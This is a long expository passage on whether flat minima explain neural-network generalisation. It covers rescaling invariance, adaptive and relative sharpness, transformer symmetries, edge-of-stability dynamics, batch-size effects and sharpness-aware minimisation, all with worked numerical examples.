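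A single steep direction may be harmless, but looking at many eigenvalues instead of just the largest only partly avoids the rescaling problem in deeper networks. Dinh and colleagues show that if the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any value M. With r = 5,000 and n = 1,000, that makes at least 4,000 steep directions. The theorem guarantees nothing if r is smaller than n, which may be common in heavily overparameterised networks, where the Hessian has many zero eigenvalues.

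Volume fails as a measure of flatness for a different reason. Dinh and colleagues prove that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's region of nearly constant loss has infinite volume around every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, if the whole region is measured rather than a box of tolerances. All minima are therefore equally flat by this measure. In the two-weight example, the region is a band around the curve ab = 1, and its width shrinks like 1/a as a grows, too slowly for the total area to be finite.

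Rescaling can also raise worst-case sharpness within a fixed distance ρ. It can shrink the first layer until its length is ρ, and then a step of length ρ can set the whole layer to zero. The network then gives the same output for every input, so its loss is at least that of the best constant prediction.

Keskar and colleagues use a box in which each weight w can move by up to ε(|w| + 1). This limit is nearly proportional to |w| for large weights and nearly fixed for small ones, so the box falls between relative and fixed perturbations. For ε = 0.001, the highest loss in the box is about 0.000008 at a = b = 1 and about 0.000073 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. In this example, rescaling therefore raises their sharpness measure about ninefold and λ_max fiftyfold.

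### Changing the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues also make a more general argument that doesn't require ReLU units. Suppose we describe the same family of networks with a new parameter η (not the learning rate), where θ = g(η) for some invertible function g. At a minimum of the loss, the curvature with respect to η is the curvature with respect to θ times the squared slope of g.

For example, let θ = g(η) = η³, and suppose that the loss has two minima with the same curvature, at θ = 1 and θ = 8. The slope of g is 3 at the first minimum and 12 at the second, so the curvatures in η are 9 and 144 times the curvature in θ. One minimum is now sixteen times as sharp as the other, although neither network's predictions have changed.

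Weight normalisation, a change of coordinates used in practice, writes a weight vector as s·v/‖v‖, where s sets the length and v only the direction. Doubling v leaves the network's function unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by four, so scaling up v can bring that curvature arbitrarily close to zero.

This argument shows that λ_max has no meaning independent of how the network is parameterised. It is a weaker objection to experiments that compare networks with the same architecture, because they use the same coordinates for every network. It matters most in studies that compare networks with and without a normalisation step.

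### What the argument refutes

A network with a large λ_max can still generalise well. Any good ReLU network at a minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be rescaled to raise λ_max above a million without changing its test error. Test error therefore can't be calculated from λ_max alone.

Rescaling a sharp copy of a network can lower its λ_max without changing its predictions, so test performance stays exactly the same. Lowering the λ_max of a trained network therefore does not in itself improve generalisation. A causal claim has to be about training, where a method that lowers λ_max may also change which function the network learns.

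Rescaling does not rule out two weaker claims. First, ordinary training may produce networks whose λ_max correlates with their test performance, and Dinh and colleagues grant that researchers have observed well-generalising minima to be flatter. Second, a small λ_max may be sufficient for good generalisation. The construction makes a sharp copy of a good network, whereas a counterexample to sufficiency would be a flat network that generalises badly. Rescaling can also flatten a bad network, but in a plain ReLU network it cannot reduce λ_max below a bound like the 2|k| above. Whether this bound is higher for bad networks than for good ones is a separate question.

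### Would training reach such weights?

A defender of flatness can reply that SGD is unlikely to end at a = 10 and b = 0.1, and the two-weight example supports this.

If the steps are very short, a² and b² both change at the rate −2ab(ab − 1), so the difference a² − b² keeps its starting value, D, throughout training. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b² and ab = 1 at the end of training, the final λ_max is √(D² + 4). A run that starts at a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 has D = 0.24 and ends with a λ_max of 2.01. Reaching 100.01 would require a starting value of a near 10, which is much larger than usual.

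Gradient descent cannot settle at a very sharp minimum if the step size η is large. Near the minimum, each step multiplies the displacement along the top eigenvector by 1 − ηλ_max. For η = 0.1 and λ_max = 100.01, this factor is about −9, so the displacement grows ninefold per step. Gradient descent can settle there only if η is below about 0.02.

Weight decay also pulls the weights towards a = b = 1, because it penalises a² + b², which equals λ_max on the curve.

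The reply works against the extreme constructions, but λ_max is still not a precise measure. A run with D = 5 ends with a λ_max of 5.4 and learns the same function as the run that ended at 2.01, so the scale of the starting weights can change λ_max without affecting test performance. Training can also create the imbalance. In the linear networks that Xu and colleagues analysed, uneven label noise drove SGD from balanced weights towards a λ_max of 72, again without changing the function.

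### How flat can a bad network become?

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, work out the floor for a class of networks and data, measuring flatness by the Hessian trace instead of λ_max. Their network has one hidden layer of m units and a homogeneous activation function, meaning that multiplying its input by α multiplies its output by α^c (c = 1 for ReLU and c = 2 for a quadratic unit). The inputs are Gaussian vectors with d components, there are as many training examples n as components, and the labels depend on only a few directions of the input. The network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, so many different weight settings fit the training set exactly, and some of them predict new labels badly.

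The floor follows from a short calculation for ReLU units. Consider a unit whose incoming weights have length 1 and whose outgoing weight is v. The unit is active for half of the inputs, and an input has an average squared length of d. With half the squared error as the loss, the unit adds about ½ to the trace through its outgoing weight and about v²d/2 through its incoming weights. Rescaling by α changes the sum to

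α²/2 + v²d/(2α²).

Its smallest value is |v|√d, so the smallest trace that rescaling the units can reach is √d times the sum of the absolute values of the outgoing weights.

Vardhan and colleagues consider a class of bad solutions whose hidden units point in directions nearly unrelated to those that determine the labels. The activity of these units carries almost no information about the labels, so the output layer has to fit the labels as if they were random numbers, which takes larger weights than a good network needs. Even after the best possible rescaling, the trace of these solutions is larger than the lowest trace of any solution by a factor of about n^(c/(c+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 training examples, this factor is 100 for ReLU units, where it equals √n, and about 460 for quadratic units.

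Good solutions can thus become arbitrarily sharp, but the bad ones in this class cannot become as flat as the flattest solutions. Other kinds of bad solution might, and Vardhan and colleagues rule that out only under stronger assumptions, where the label noise is tiny and the labels come from a sum of functions, each of a single direction, that a small network can approximate closely. The test loss of any solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the lowest then tends to its minimum as n grows.

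The noise has to be very small. Its standard deviation must shrink slightly faster than 1/√(mn), which is about 0.0014 for 500 examples and 1,000 hidden units, while the labels have a typical size of 1. Above that level, even a network with the right hidden units has to memorise the noise, and its floor rises to that of the bad networks.

They tested the theory with 500 examples, 100 input components and 5,000 hidden units. They fixed the hidden directions at random, varied how well these matched the true directions, and solved for the outgoing weights with the lowest floor, rather than training the networks by gradient descent. When the labels depended on five directions, the flattest networks had low test loss for every activation function. When the labels depended on one direction, this held for quadratic and leaky ReLU units but not for ReLU. In a harder case, where the labels depended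 on half of the input directions, the flattest network had a high test loss.

This result supports λ_max as a predictor only indirectly, because a high trace can come from many moderate eigenvalues, so a floor on the trace gives no comparable floor on λ_max. It also covers only the flattest solutions. Of two networks well above the floor, the sharper one may still generalise better, and neither SGD nor SAM is guaranteed in general to reach the flattest solutions. Vardhan and colleagues also cite earlier constructions, with inputs restricted to a few discrete values, where a flattest solution generalises badly.

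### Perturbations in proportion to the weights

Comparing each network's floor is one way to remove the effect of rescaling. A more common way is to change how far each weight may move. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in loss when

‖T_w⁻¹δ‖ ≤ ρ,

where δ is the perturbation and T_w is a diagonal matrix containing the sizes |w₁|, |w₂| and so on of the weights. A weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1.

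Rescaling that preserves the loss also leaves this quantity unchanged. Let A be a diagonal matrix of positive factors such that L(Aw) = L(w) for all w. If we perturb the rescaled weights by δ and write δ′ = A⁻¹δ, the loss is L(Aw + δ) = L(w + δ′). The rescaled weights have sizes T_Aw = A·T_w, so T_Aw⁻¹δ = T_w⁻¹A⁻¹Aδ′ = T_w⁻¹δ′. The perturbations allowed around Aw therefore correspond one to one with those allowed around w, and each pair has the same loss, so the largest loss is the same around both points.

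In the two-weight example, a perturbation changes a to a(1 + s) and b to b(1 + t), with s² + t² ≤ ρ². Since ab = 1, the output for x = 1 becomes (1 + s)(1 + t), which doesn't depend on a or b. For ρ = 0.1, the worst case is s = t ≈ 0.07, and adaptive sharpness is 0.011 both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1. The matching version of λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after multiplying each row and column by the size of its weight, and it is 2 at both points.

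Scaling each weight's perturbation by the weight's magnitude removes the effect of rescaling single units in fully connected layers and single channels in convolutional layers. Kwon and colleagues also offer a version that scales the perturbation of a convolutional filter by the norm of the whole filter. Scaling by the norm of an entire layer would not work, because rescaling one unit changes the layer's norm by a different factor than it changes the unit's own weights.

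Two details limit the invariance in practice. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each size for numerical stability, which matters for tiny weights. With a constant of 0.01, a weight of 0.1 may move 10% further than the definition allows, but a weight of 10 may move only 0.1% further. Biases, the constants that a network adds to the input of each unit, have a different symmetry that shifts their values. Scaling their perturbations by their size breaks this symmetry, so Kwon and colleagues also consider leaving biases unscaled.

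Adaptive sharpness still depends on how large the function's outputs are. In the two-weight example with label k, the largest eigenvalue of the scaled Hessian is 2k². Rescaling the weights cannot change this value, because it leaves the function, and therefore k, unchanged. Invariance to rescaling also does not guarantee that adaptive sharpness predicts generalisation. Kwon and colleagues found that it correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than plain sharpness did, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it does not correlate well with generalisation in modern settings.

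### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from a property of the network's features and arrive at a measure for one layer at a time. Let φ be the vector of features that enters the layer and W its weight matrix, so that the layer computes Wφ. Changing the features by a small matrix A has the same effect as changing the weights, because

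W(φ + Aφ) = (W + WA)φ.

Robustness to small changes in the features is therefore the same as flatness under weight changes of the form WA, which scale with W.

For a layer with a single output, relative flatness is the squared length of the weight vector times the trace of the Hessian for that layer. With several outputs, it is the sum over all pairs of rows of W of the dot product of the two rows times the trace of the Hessian block that links them. In the two-weight example, the layer with weight b receives the feature a, so its curvature is a² and its relative flatness is a²b², which equals 1 wherever ab = 1.

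Relative flatness does not change when one layer's weights are multiplied by α and another's are divided by α. It also stays the same when single units are rescaled, except for the units that produce the layer's own features. Suppose a layer has two features with mean zero and variance 1, and both weights are 1. With half the squared error as the loss, its relative flatness is 2 × 2 = 4. Multiplying one feature by 10 and its weight by 0.1 leaves the function unchanged but raises relative flatness to 1.01 × 101 ≈ 102. To remove this dependence, Petzka and colleagues first divide each feature by its spread over the training set, which brings the value back to 4. Adding the same vector to every row of a final softmax layer's weights also leaves relative flatness unchanged, but it can change a proxy that takes less computation, the layer's total squared weights multiplied by its Hessian trace.

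Petzka and colleagues split the generalisation gap into two parts, one reflecting how well the training examples represent the data and the other reflecting robustness to changes in the features. Relative flatness, which does not change when the weights are rescaled without changing the function, approximates the second part only if labels are locally constant, meaning that a small change in the features of a training example does not change its correct label. In tests on synthetic data with two classes, the correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap strengthened as the classes moved further apart, and it disappeared when the labels were not locally constant.

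### The larger symmetry of transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have a much larger set of function-preserving weight changes than rescaling alone. Their attention layers score how relevant one word is to another using a product GHᵀ of two weight matrices, one for queries and one for keys. For any invertible matrix A, replacing G with GA⁻¹ and H with HAᵀ leaves the product the same. Rescaling is the special case where A is diagonal, while a general A also mixes the columns of G and H.

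Adaptive sharpness does not remove this mixing. Let G and H each have one row with two entries, and let the loss be half the squared difference between GHᵀ and 1. With G = H = (1, 0), the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian scaled by weight sizes is 2. With G = (11, 10) and H = (1, −1), GHᵀ is still 11 − 10 = 1, but the eigenvalue is 442. Dinh and colleagues' objection to λ_max therefore also applies to adaptive sharpness, which was meant to answer it.

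Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, count the directions in which the weights can move without changing the network's function. A self-attention layer whose matrices all have width d has 4d² weights. One mixing symmetry links queries to keys and another links values to the output matrix, and each accounts for d² of these directions. Half of the layer's weight dimensions are therefore redundant, or 8,192 of 16,384 when d = 64.

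Their remedy is to treat all weight settings that the symmetry connects as a single point in a space called a quotient manifold. They then define sharpness as the largest rise in loss over short paths in this space. At each weight setting, they discard the directions that only move between equivalent settings and keep the perpendicular ones, which change the function. They measure lengths in a way that the symmetry does not affect, for example by dividing out the size and overlap of the columns of G and H. They also replace straight steps with geodesics, which are the equivalent of straight lines in a curved space.

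In the two-weight example, this construction measures a step by its relative changes in a and b, as adaptive sharpness does. The directions that change the function are those where both weights change by the same proportion, and a geodesic along them multiplies both by e^s. The output becomes e^(2s), and a length limit of ρ allows s up to ρ/√2. For ρ = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.0115 for every pair with ab = 1. This is slightly more than the 0.0107 that adaptive sharpness gives, because the geodesic curves.

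For attention layers, da Silva and colleagues approximate the geodesic by a straight step plus a correction for curvature. Dropping the correction gives existing adaptive measures for suitable definitions of length. They report that keeping it recovers a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation in image and text transformers.

More than one definition of length respects the symmetry, however. Da Silva and colleagues give two, which lead to different formulas for sharpness in a simple linear network. One formula weights each error in the learned coefficients by the size of the coefficient, at least for small ρ, and the other does not. Removing the symmetry guarantees that equivalent networks get the same score, but it does not determine how the scores of two different functions should compare.

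## Raising the learning rate

The learning rate η changes λ_max during training, whereas rescaling can change it after training without changing the network's predictions. In full-batch gradient descent, η largely determines the final λ_max. Higher learning rates also often improve test accuracy, so much of the evidence for a link between λ_max and generalisation comes from experiments that vary η, as do some of the clearest counterexamples.

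### The limit at 2/η

Suppose the loss is quadratic along one direction, with curvature λ. At a distance x from the minimum, the slope is λx. Gradient descent subtracts η times the slope, so

x_new = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

After t steps, the weight's distance from the minimum is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. If ηλ is less than 1, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the weight jumps over the minimum at every step but lands closer each time. If λ exceeds 2/η, then 1 − ηλ is below −1, and every jump lands further away. With many weights, the same rule holds separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η makes gradient descent diverge.

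Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1, for which the limit on the learning rate is 2/20 = 0.1. Suppose training starts at a distance of 1 from the minimum in both directions, where the loss is 10.5. With η = 0.09, each step multiplies the two distances by −0.8 and 0.91, and after 20 steps the loss is about 0.013. With η = 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89. After 20 steps, the distance has shrunk in the flat direction but grown to about 38 in the steep direction, and the loss is about 14,700.

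The limit on λ_max depends on the optimiser as well as on η. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. For β = 0.9, Cohen and colleagues' formulas put the limit at 3.8/η for standard momentum and about 1.36/η for Nesterov's variant. At η = 0.01, the limit for gradient descent is therefore 200 without momentum, 380 with standard momentum and about 136 with Nesterov momentum. Networks trained with different optimisers can differ in λ_max for this reason alone.

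### The edge of stability

The usual advice is to choose a learning rate η below 2/λ_max. This is hard to follow in neural networks because λ_max changes during training. Cohen and colleagues found that as long as λ_max is below 2/η, full-batch gradient descent tends to raise it, an effect they call progressive sharpening. They do not know why it happens. It is weaker in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks.

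In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λ_max, climbed to 200, which is 2/η. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and after about 215 steps the training loss spiked. λ_max then hovered at or just above 200, and the loss continued to fall over long stretches while rising on many individual steps, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing. This regime is called the edge of stability.

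In one experiment, λ_max began to rise again as soon as the learning rate was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, and it stopped only at the new limit of 300. The higher learning rate had kept gradient descent away from sharper solutions.

Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern in eleven small architectures, three standard image classifiers and a transformer trained on text. Avoiding the regime requires a very small learning rate. To stay stable throughout training, the VGG network whose λ_max peaked at 2227.6 would need η below 0.0009 and therefore at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 steps it took with η = 0.16.

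Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim about generalisation, but their result limits how much λ_max can predict. If λ_max ends near 2/η, networks trained with the same learning rate η have nearly the same λ_max, however much their test accuracies differ. In a sweep over learning rates, a correlation between λ_max and test accuracy then reflects the correlation between the learning rate and test accuracy. The link between λ_max and the learning rate is weaker with cross-entropy loss, because λ_max falls again at the end of training.

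### Why λ_max stops rising

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot explain why λ_max stops rising at the limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) adds a cubic term to the expansion of the loss, which describes how the curvature changes. The idea comes from earlier work by Damian and colleagues. With this term included, oscillation along the top eigenvector lowers λ_max.

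A loss with two weights, x and y, shows how:

L = ½yx² − y.

The curvature in the x direction is y, which is almost exactly λ_max when y is large. The term −y plays the part of progressive sharpening, because it rewards a larger y. Gradient descent gives

x_new = (1 − ηy)x,
y_new = y + η(1 − x²/2).

With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. While x is close to zero, y climbs by 0.01 per step. At y = 204, each step multiplies x by −1.04, so the oscillation doubles in size about every 18 steps. Once x² is greater than 2, y starts to fall, and at x = 4 it falls by 0.07 per step. When y drops below 200, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again. The sign of x flips at every step, but the equation for y contains only x², so the oscillation pushes y down on both sides of the valley.

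Over many cycles, y has no net change if x² averages 2. Cohen, Damian and colleagues use this kind of balance to describe training without following each oscillation. Their central flow is a smooth path that follows the gradient, with an added push towards lower λ_max just strong enough to hold λ_max at 2/η. The loss falls steadily along this path, and the jumps in the measured loss come from the oscillation around it. They derive the flow by informal reasoning, but it accurately predicts the long-run loss curves of several practical architectures. It covers only full-batch training, and it assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it.

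### Small batches settle below the limit

With SGD, λ_max usually stays below 2/η, and further below for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different measure of curvature that settles at 2/η. This measure, batch sharpness, is the average of g_BᵀH_Bg_B over batches, divided by the average squared length of g_B, where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch B. It measures the typical curvature of a batch's loss along the step SGD takes on that batch.

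Batch sharpness can be much higher than λ_max. Suppose there are two training examples, and the loss on the first has curvature 200 along weight 1 and is flat along weight 2, while the reverse is true for the second. The average loss has curvature 100 along both weights, so λ_max is 100. With batches of one example, the gradient always points along the steep direction of the current example, so batch sharpness is 200. At η = 0.01, the stability limit 2/η is 200, so full-batch gradient descent is far below the limit, but SGD with single examples is exactly at it.

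Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared-error loss. Batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there at every batch size. λ_max stopped rising at about the same time but below 2/η, and its level was always lower for smaller batches. Above a critical batch size, λ_max approached its full-batch value.

They also raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size partway through training. Either change made the loss spike and pushed λ_max down, even though λ_max had been below both the old limit and the new one. If λ_max controlled stability, neither change should have disturbed training. They conclude that the plateau in λ_max is a by-product of the limit on batch sharpness. The plateau also depends on the path of training. After a cut in the learning rate, λ_max rose again but ended lower than in a run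 that had used the smaller learning rate from the start.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the size of the gap below 2/η from gradient noise. In the two-weight example, suppose that batch noise with variance σ² adds a random kick to x at each step. For y to stay level, x² must still average 2. The noise keeps adding to x², so the factor (1 − ηy)² has to shrink x² by the same amount, which is possible only if y is below 2/η. The balance gives

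y ≈ 2/η − ησ²/4.

With η = 0.01 and σ² = 4,000, y settles near 190 instead of 200. Halving the batch size doubles σ², so y settles near 180. The general formula multiplies the gap below 200 by the strength of the effect that lowers λ_max and divides it by the rate of progressive sharpening.

In a fully connected network trained on 5,000 images with η = 0.01, Liao and colleagues measured a λ_max of 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, λ_max was about 202 with the full batch and about 131 with batches of 50. Their theory predicts that doubling the batch size halves the gap. In the fully connected network, doubling the batch size cut the gap by a factor of about 2.4.

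The two studies disagree about what lowers λ_max. In Liao and colleagues' model, gradient noise is enough. Andreyev and Beneventano added several kinds of random noise to full-batch gradients, and λ_max settled well below 2/η only when the noise preserved the structure of mini-batches, so that the curvature also varied from step to step. They also found no single power law linking the batch size to the gap between λ_max and 2/η. Both studies used small image classifiers, so they may disagree because they covered different networks and batch sizes.

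Either mechanism explains why small batches lead to flatter solutions, but not why those solutions should generalise better. Andreyev and Beneventano leave open whether the effect is beneficial.

### Equal λ_max, different accuracy

Kaur and colleagues directly tested the link between the largest Hessian eigenvalue and generalisation. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, using SGD with a constant learning rate, and stopped each run at 99% training accuracy. They tried many learning rates, each with batch sizes of 100 and 5,000 and five random seeds, and used the same starting weights in every setting.

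With batches of 100, λ_max fell and test accuracy improved as the learning rate rose, which supports the usual view. With batches of 5,000, λ_max also fell, staying close to 2/η, but test accuracy levelled off. At batch sizes in between, the benefit of a higher learning rate shrank gradually as the batch grew and sometimes reversed, even though λ_max still fell as the learning rate rose.

Small batches gave a lower λ_max than large ones at the same learning rate, but this does not fully explain their higher accuracy. Kaur and colleagues plotted test accuracy against λ_max for all the runs. In several ranges, small-batch runs were much more accurate than large-batch runs with similar λ_max. This held even at very low λ_max, which counts against the explanation that flatness helps only below some λ_max that the large-batch runs never reached.

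In another experiment, they changed the learning rate η and batch size S together, keeping the ratio of batch size to learning rate fixed. At a ratio of 20,000, a learning rate of 0.005 goes with batches of 100, and 0.025 goes with batches of 500. The final test accuracies were similar, as the work of Jastrzębski and colleagues on η/S would suggest, but λ_max tended to be lowest at η = 0.025 and highest at η = 0.005 throughout training. They ran each combination five times and found the same pattern at other ratios.

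The formula of Liao and colleagues suggests why the ratio of learning rate to batch size determines accuracy but not λ_max. The gap between λ_max and its limit, 2/η, is proportional to η times the noise variance, and so to this ratio. If nothing else changes, runs with the same ratio have the same gap. But the limit drops from 400 at η = 0.005 to 80 at η = 0.025, so the runs with the higher learning rate must end with a lower λ_max. Lowering λ_max in this way was not enough to improve their accuracy.

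Kaur and colleagues repeated the learning-rate experiment after replacing the ReLU units in VGG-11 with smooth GELU units. As the learning rate rose, accuracy again rose with small batches and eventually fell with large ones. λ_max fell in both cases. They also repeated the fixed-ratio experiment on a Fixup ResNet-32, which uses carefully chosen initial weights instead of normalisation, with four runs for each combination. Runs with the same ratio again had similar accuracy but different λ_max.

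Kaur and colleagues computed λ_max on only a subset of the training images, though this is unlikely to reverse a steady downward trend. All their networks are small by current standards. They measured only λ_max and say that their conclusions may not carry over to the Hessian trace, so the small-batch networks could still be flatter on average than large-batch networks with the same λ_max.

The levelling off at large batches also depends on the architecture. In networks with batch normalisation, higher learning rates improved accuracy at a batch size of 5,000. The counterexample therefore applies to fewer networks, but λ_max doesn't explain the difference, because it was about the same with and without normalisation.

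### Instability and better solutions

The strongest evidence that the edge of stability improves generalisation comes from training without batch noise. In *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, Wang and Roberts (2025) trained small networks with full-batch gradient descent over a wide range of learning rates, up to the point of divergence. They trained fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and VGG-10 networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, each to more than 99.99% training accuracy.

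Validation accuracy was flat for learning rates below the stability limit, rose sharply above it, and fell again at very high rates. Wang and Roberts attribute the gains to the instability itself, because if longer steps alone explained them, there would be no reason for them to start at the limit.

They then trained larger networks on all of CIFAR-10. The table shows validation accuracy by learning rate. The larger training set adds cropped and flipped copies of the images.

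| Network and training set | η = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 50,000 images | 67.1% | 68.4% | 70.5% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| VGG-19, 500,000 images | 78.1% | 80.6% | 81.7% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| ResNet-20, 500,000 images | 83.7% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 86.5% | 87.0% | 87.3% |

The ResNet diverged at a learning rate of 6.4. These larger runs show that high learning rates help without batch noise, but they don't show that flatness is the reason. Wang and Roberts did not compute the stability limit for these networks because it would have taken too much computation.

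Another of their experiments avoids a problem with most learning-rate sweeps, in which λ_max is low at high learning rates simply because 2/η is low. They started VGG-10 networks at a high learning rate and switched them to 0.021 when training accuracy reached 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, so λ_max could rise to the same limit of 2/η, about 95, in every network. Networks that had spent longer at the high learning rate ended with a lower λ_max and higher test accuracy. Early instability thus had a lasting effect on both.

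This is better evidence for a link between λ_max and generalisation than a simple sweep, but a longer phase at a high learning rate could also have improved the network's features, regardless of any change in λ_max.

#### How instability could flatten the solution

Wang and Roberts propose a mechanism based on how the top Hessian eigenvector rotates during training. They show that, in a network whose output is the product of its two weights, stable training turns this eigenvector towards the sharper weight and unstable training turns it away. Higher learning rates cause larger rotations, which expose training to more varied curvature. In experiments on fully connected networks, the direction of rotation also reversed when training crossed the stability limit.

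They model the resulting changes as a random walk in the logarithm of a quantity U that measures how far the loss departs from a quadratic. Each step is equally likely to go up or down, and steps are larger when U is larger. Suppose log U is 100 and each step raises or lowers it by 10%. After two steps, the four equally likely values are 121, 99, 99 and 81. The mean is still 100, but the median is 99. With more steps, log U falls in most runs but ends up very high in a few. Because they assume that sharpness rises with U, most runs in the model also become flatter.

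Wang and Roberts's proof depends on the assumptions that the ups and downs are equally likely and that their size grows with the degree of instability. They offer measurements in support, but do not derive either assumption from gradient descent on a real network. The theory also covers only flatness and does not connect it to test error.

#### The comparison with SGD

Wang and Roberts also varied the learning rate and the strength of the batch noise separately. If SGD behaved like the stochastic differential equation that Jastrzębski and colleagues used, only the learning rate times the squared noise strength would matter. A learning rate of 0.002 with full noise should then generalise as well as a learning rate of 0.013 with 39% of the noise. The higher learning rate generalised better, which suggests that raising the learning rate has benefits beyond adding noise.

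Wang and Roberts used the switching experiment to compare full-batch gradient descent with SGD in batches of 32. The two methods reached similar sharpness, but SGD with a high learning rate consistently generalised better. Kaur and colleagues had similarly found that VGG-11 networks with equal λ_max could differ in accuracy. Wang and Roberts still favour flatness as an explanation.

Results on large batches appear to conflict. Kaur and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off as the learning rate rose, while Wang and Roberts found large gains even with the full batch. Normalisation may account for much of the difference. Wang and Roberts used a form of batch normalisation computed over groups of 1,024 images, and Kaur and colleagues also saw gains at large batch sizes once they added batch normalisation. Wang and Roberts also saw accuracy fall at very high learning rates, which fits the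 results of Kaur and colleagues because λ_max should continue to fall with 2/η in that range.

### Low weight norm against low sharpness

A learning rate that is too high may harm generalisation because flatness involves a trade-off. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) measured λ_max and the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, at the end of full-batch training. In their basic experiment, they trained fully connected networks on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using the same starting weights for every learning rate and stopping at the same training loss.

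λ_max and the ℓ₁ norm barely changed with the learning rate η until η reached a critical value of 2/s, where s is the highest λ_max that training reaches with infinitely small steps. Above this value, λ_max fell in proportion to 1/η while the norm rose roughly linearly. The same trade-off appeared in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, and with other norms.

Test loss followed neither quantity consistently. For MNIST with squared-error loss, the curve was U-shaped, with the lowest test loss at an intermediate learning rate. The U was weaker for CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and absent for CIFAR-10 with squared error. Raising the learning rate somewhat above the critical rate always lowered test loss, which fits Wang and Roberts's findings. But wherever the curve was U-shaped, the flattest network did not have the lowest test loss.

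Matveev and colleagues analyse the trade-off in a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input by the square of its own weight and adds up the results. With two inputs and squared weights c₁ and c₂, the network's output is c₁x₁ + c₂x₂. Suppose it is trained on a single example with inputs 1 and 4 and label 4, using half the squared error as the loss. Every non-negative pair with c₁ + 4c₂ = 4 is then an interpolating solution, and λ_max at such a solution is 4(c₁ + 16c₂).

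| Solution | c₁ | c₂ | c₁ + c₂ | λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest norm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| In between | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Flattest | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The lowest-norm solution uses only the larger input, because a small coefficient is enough to produce the label. The flattest solution instead uses only the smaller input, which makes the output less sensitive to changes in the weights. Matveev and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of positive inputs.

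With very small steps and small, equal starting weights, gradient descent ends near the lowest-norm solution. With η = 0.05, it cannot settle where λ_max exceeds 40, so it must end at the in-between solution or somewhere flatter. Above η = 0.125, it cannot settle at any solution.

The best solution depends on the true coefficients. Suppose they are 2 and 0.5, and that new inputs are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The in-between solution has a test loss of zero, and the lowest-norm and flattest solutions each have a test loss of 2.125. If the true coefficients are instead 0 and 1, the lowest-norm solution has a test loss of zero and the flattest has 8.5. Each solution's λ_max is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the training example and the weights.

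Matveev and colleagues prove that, in their regression model, neither the flattest solution nor the lowest-norm solution has the lowest expected test error, but the lowest-norm solution is the better of the two. In a similarly simple classification model, the flattest solution does better.

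## Penalising sharpness during training

Batch size and learning rate change λ_max as a side effect, whereas sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to reduce sharpness. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM often improves test accuracy, which many researchers have taken as evidence that flat solutions generalise better. Whether it is evidence about λ_max depends on which measure of sharpness SAM penalises.

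### One step of SAM

The ideal objective of SAM is the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, plus ordinary weight decay. Finding that highest loss exactly would take a long search at every training step, so SAM makes do with one gradient step:

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
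4. Go back to w and take an ordinary descent step using the gradient from the new point.

Each update needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as long as an SGD update.

For the loss ½(20x² + y²), which is steep in x and gentle in y, the gradient at (0.1, 1) is (2, 1). With ρ = 0.1, SAM's uphill step leads to about (0.189, 1.045), where the gradient is (3.79, 1.04). SAM uses this second gradient for its update, which is therefore about 90% longer in x and 4% longer in y than SGD's.

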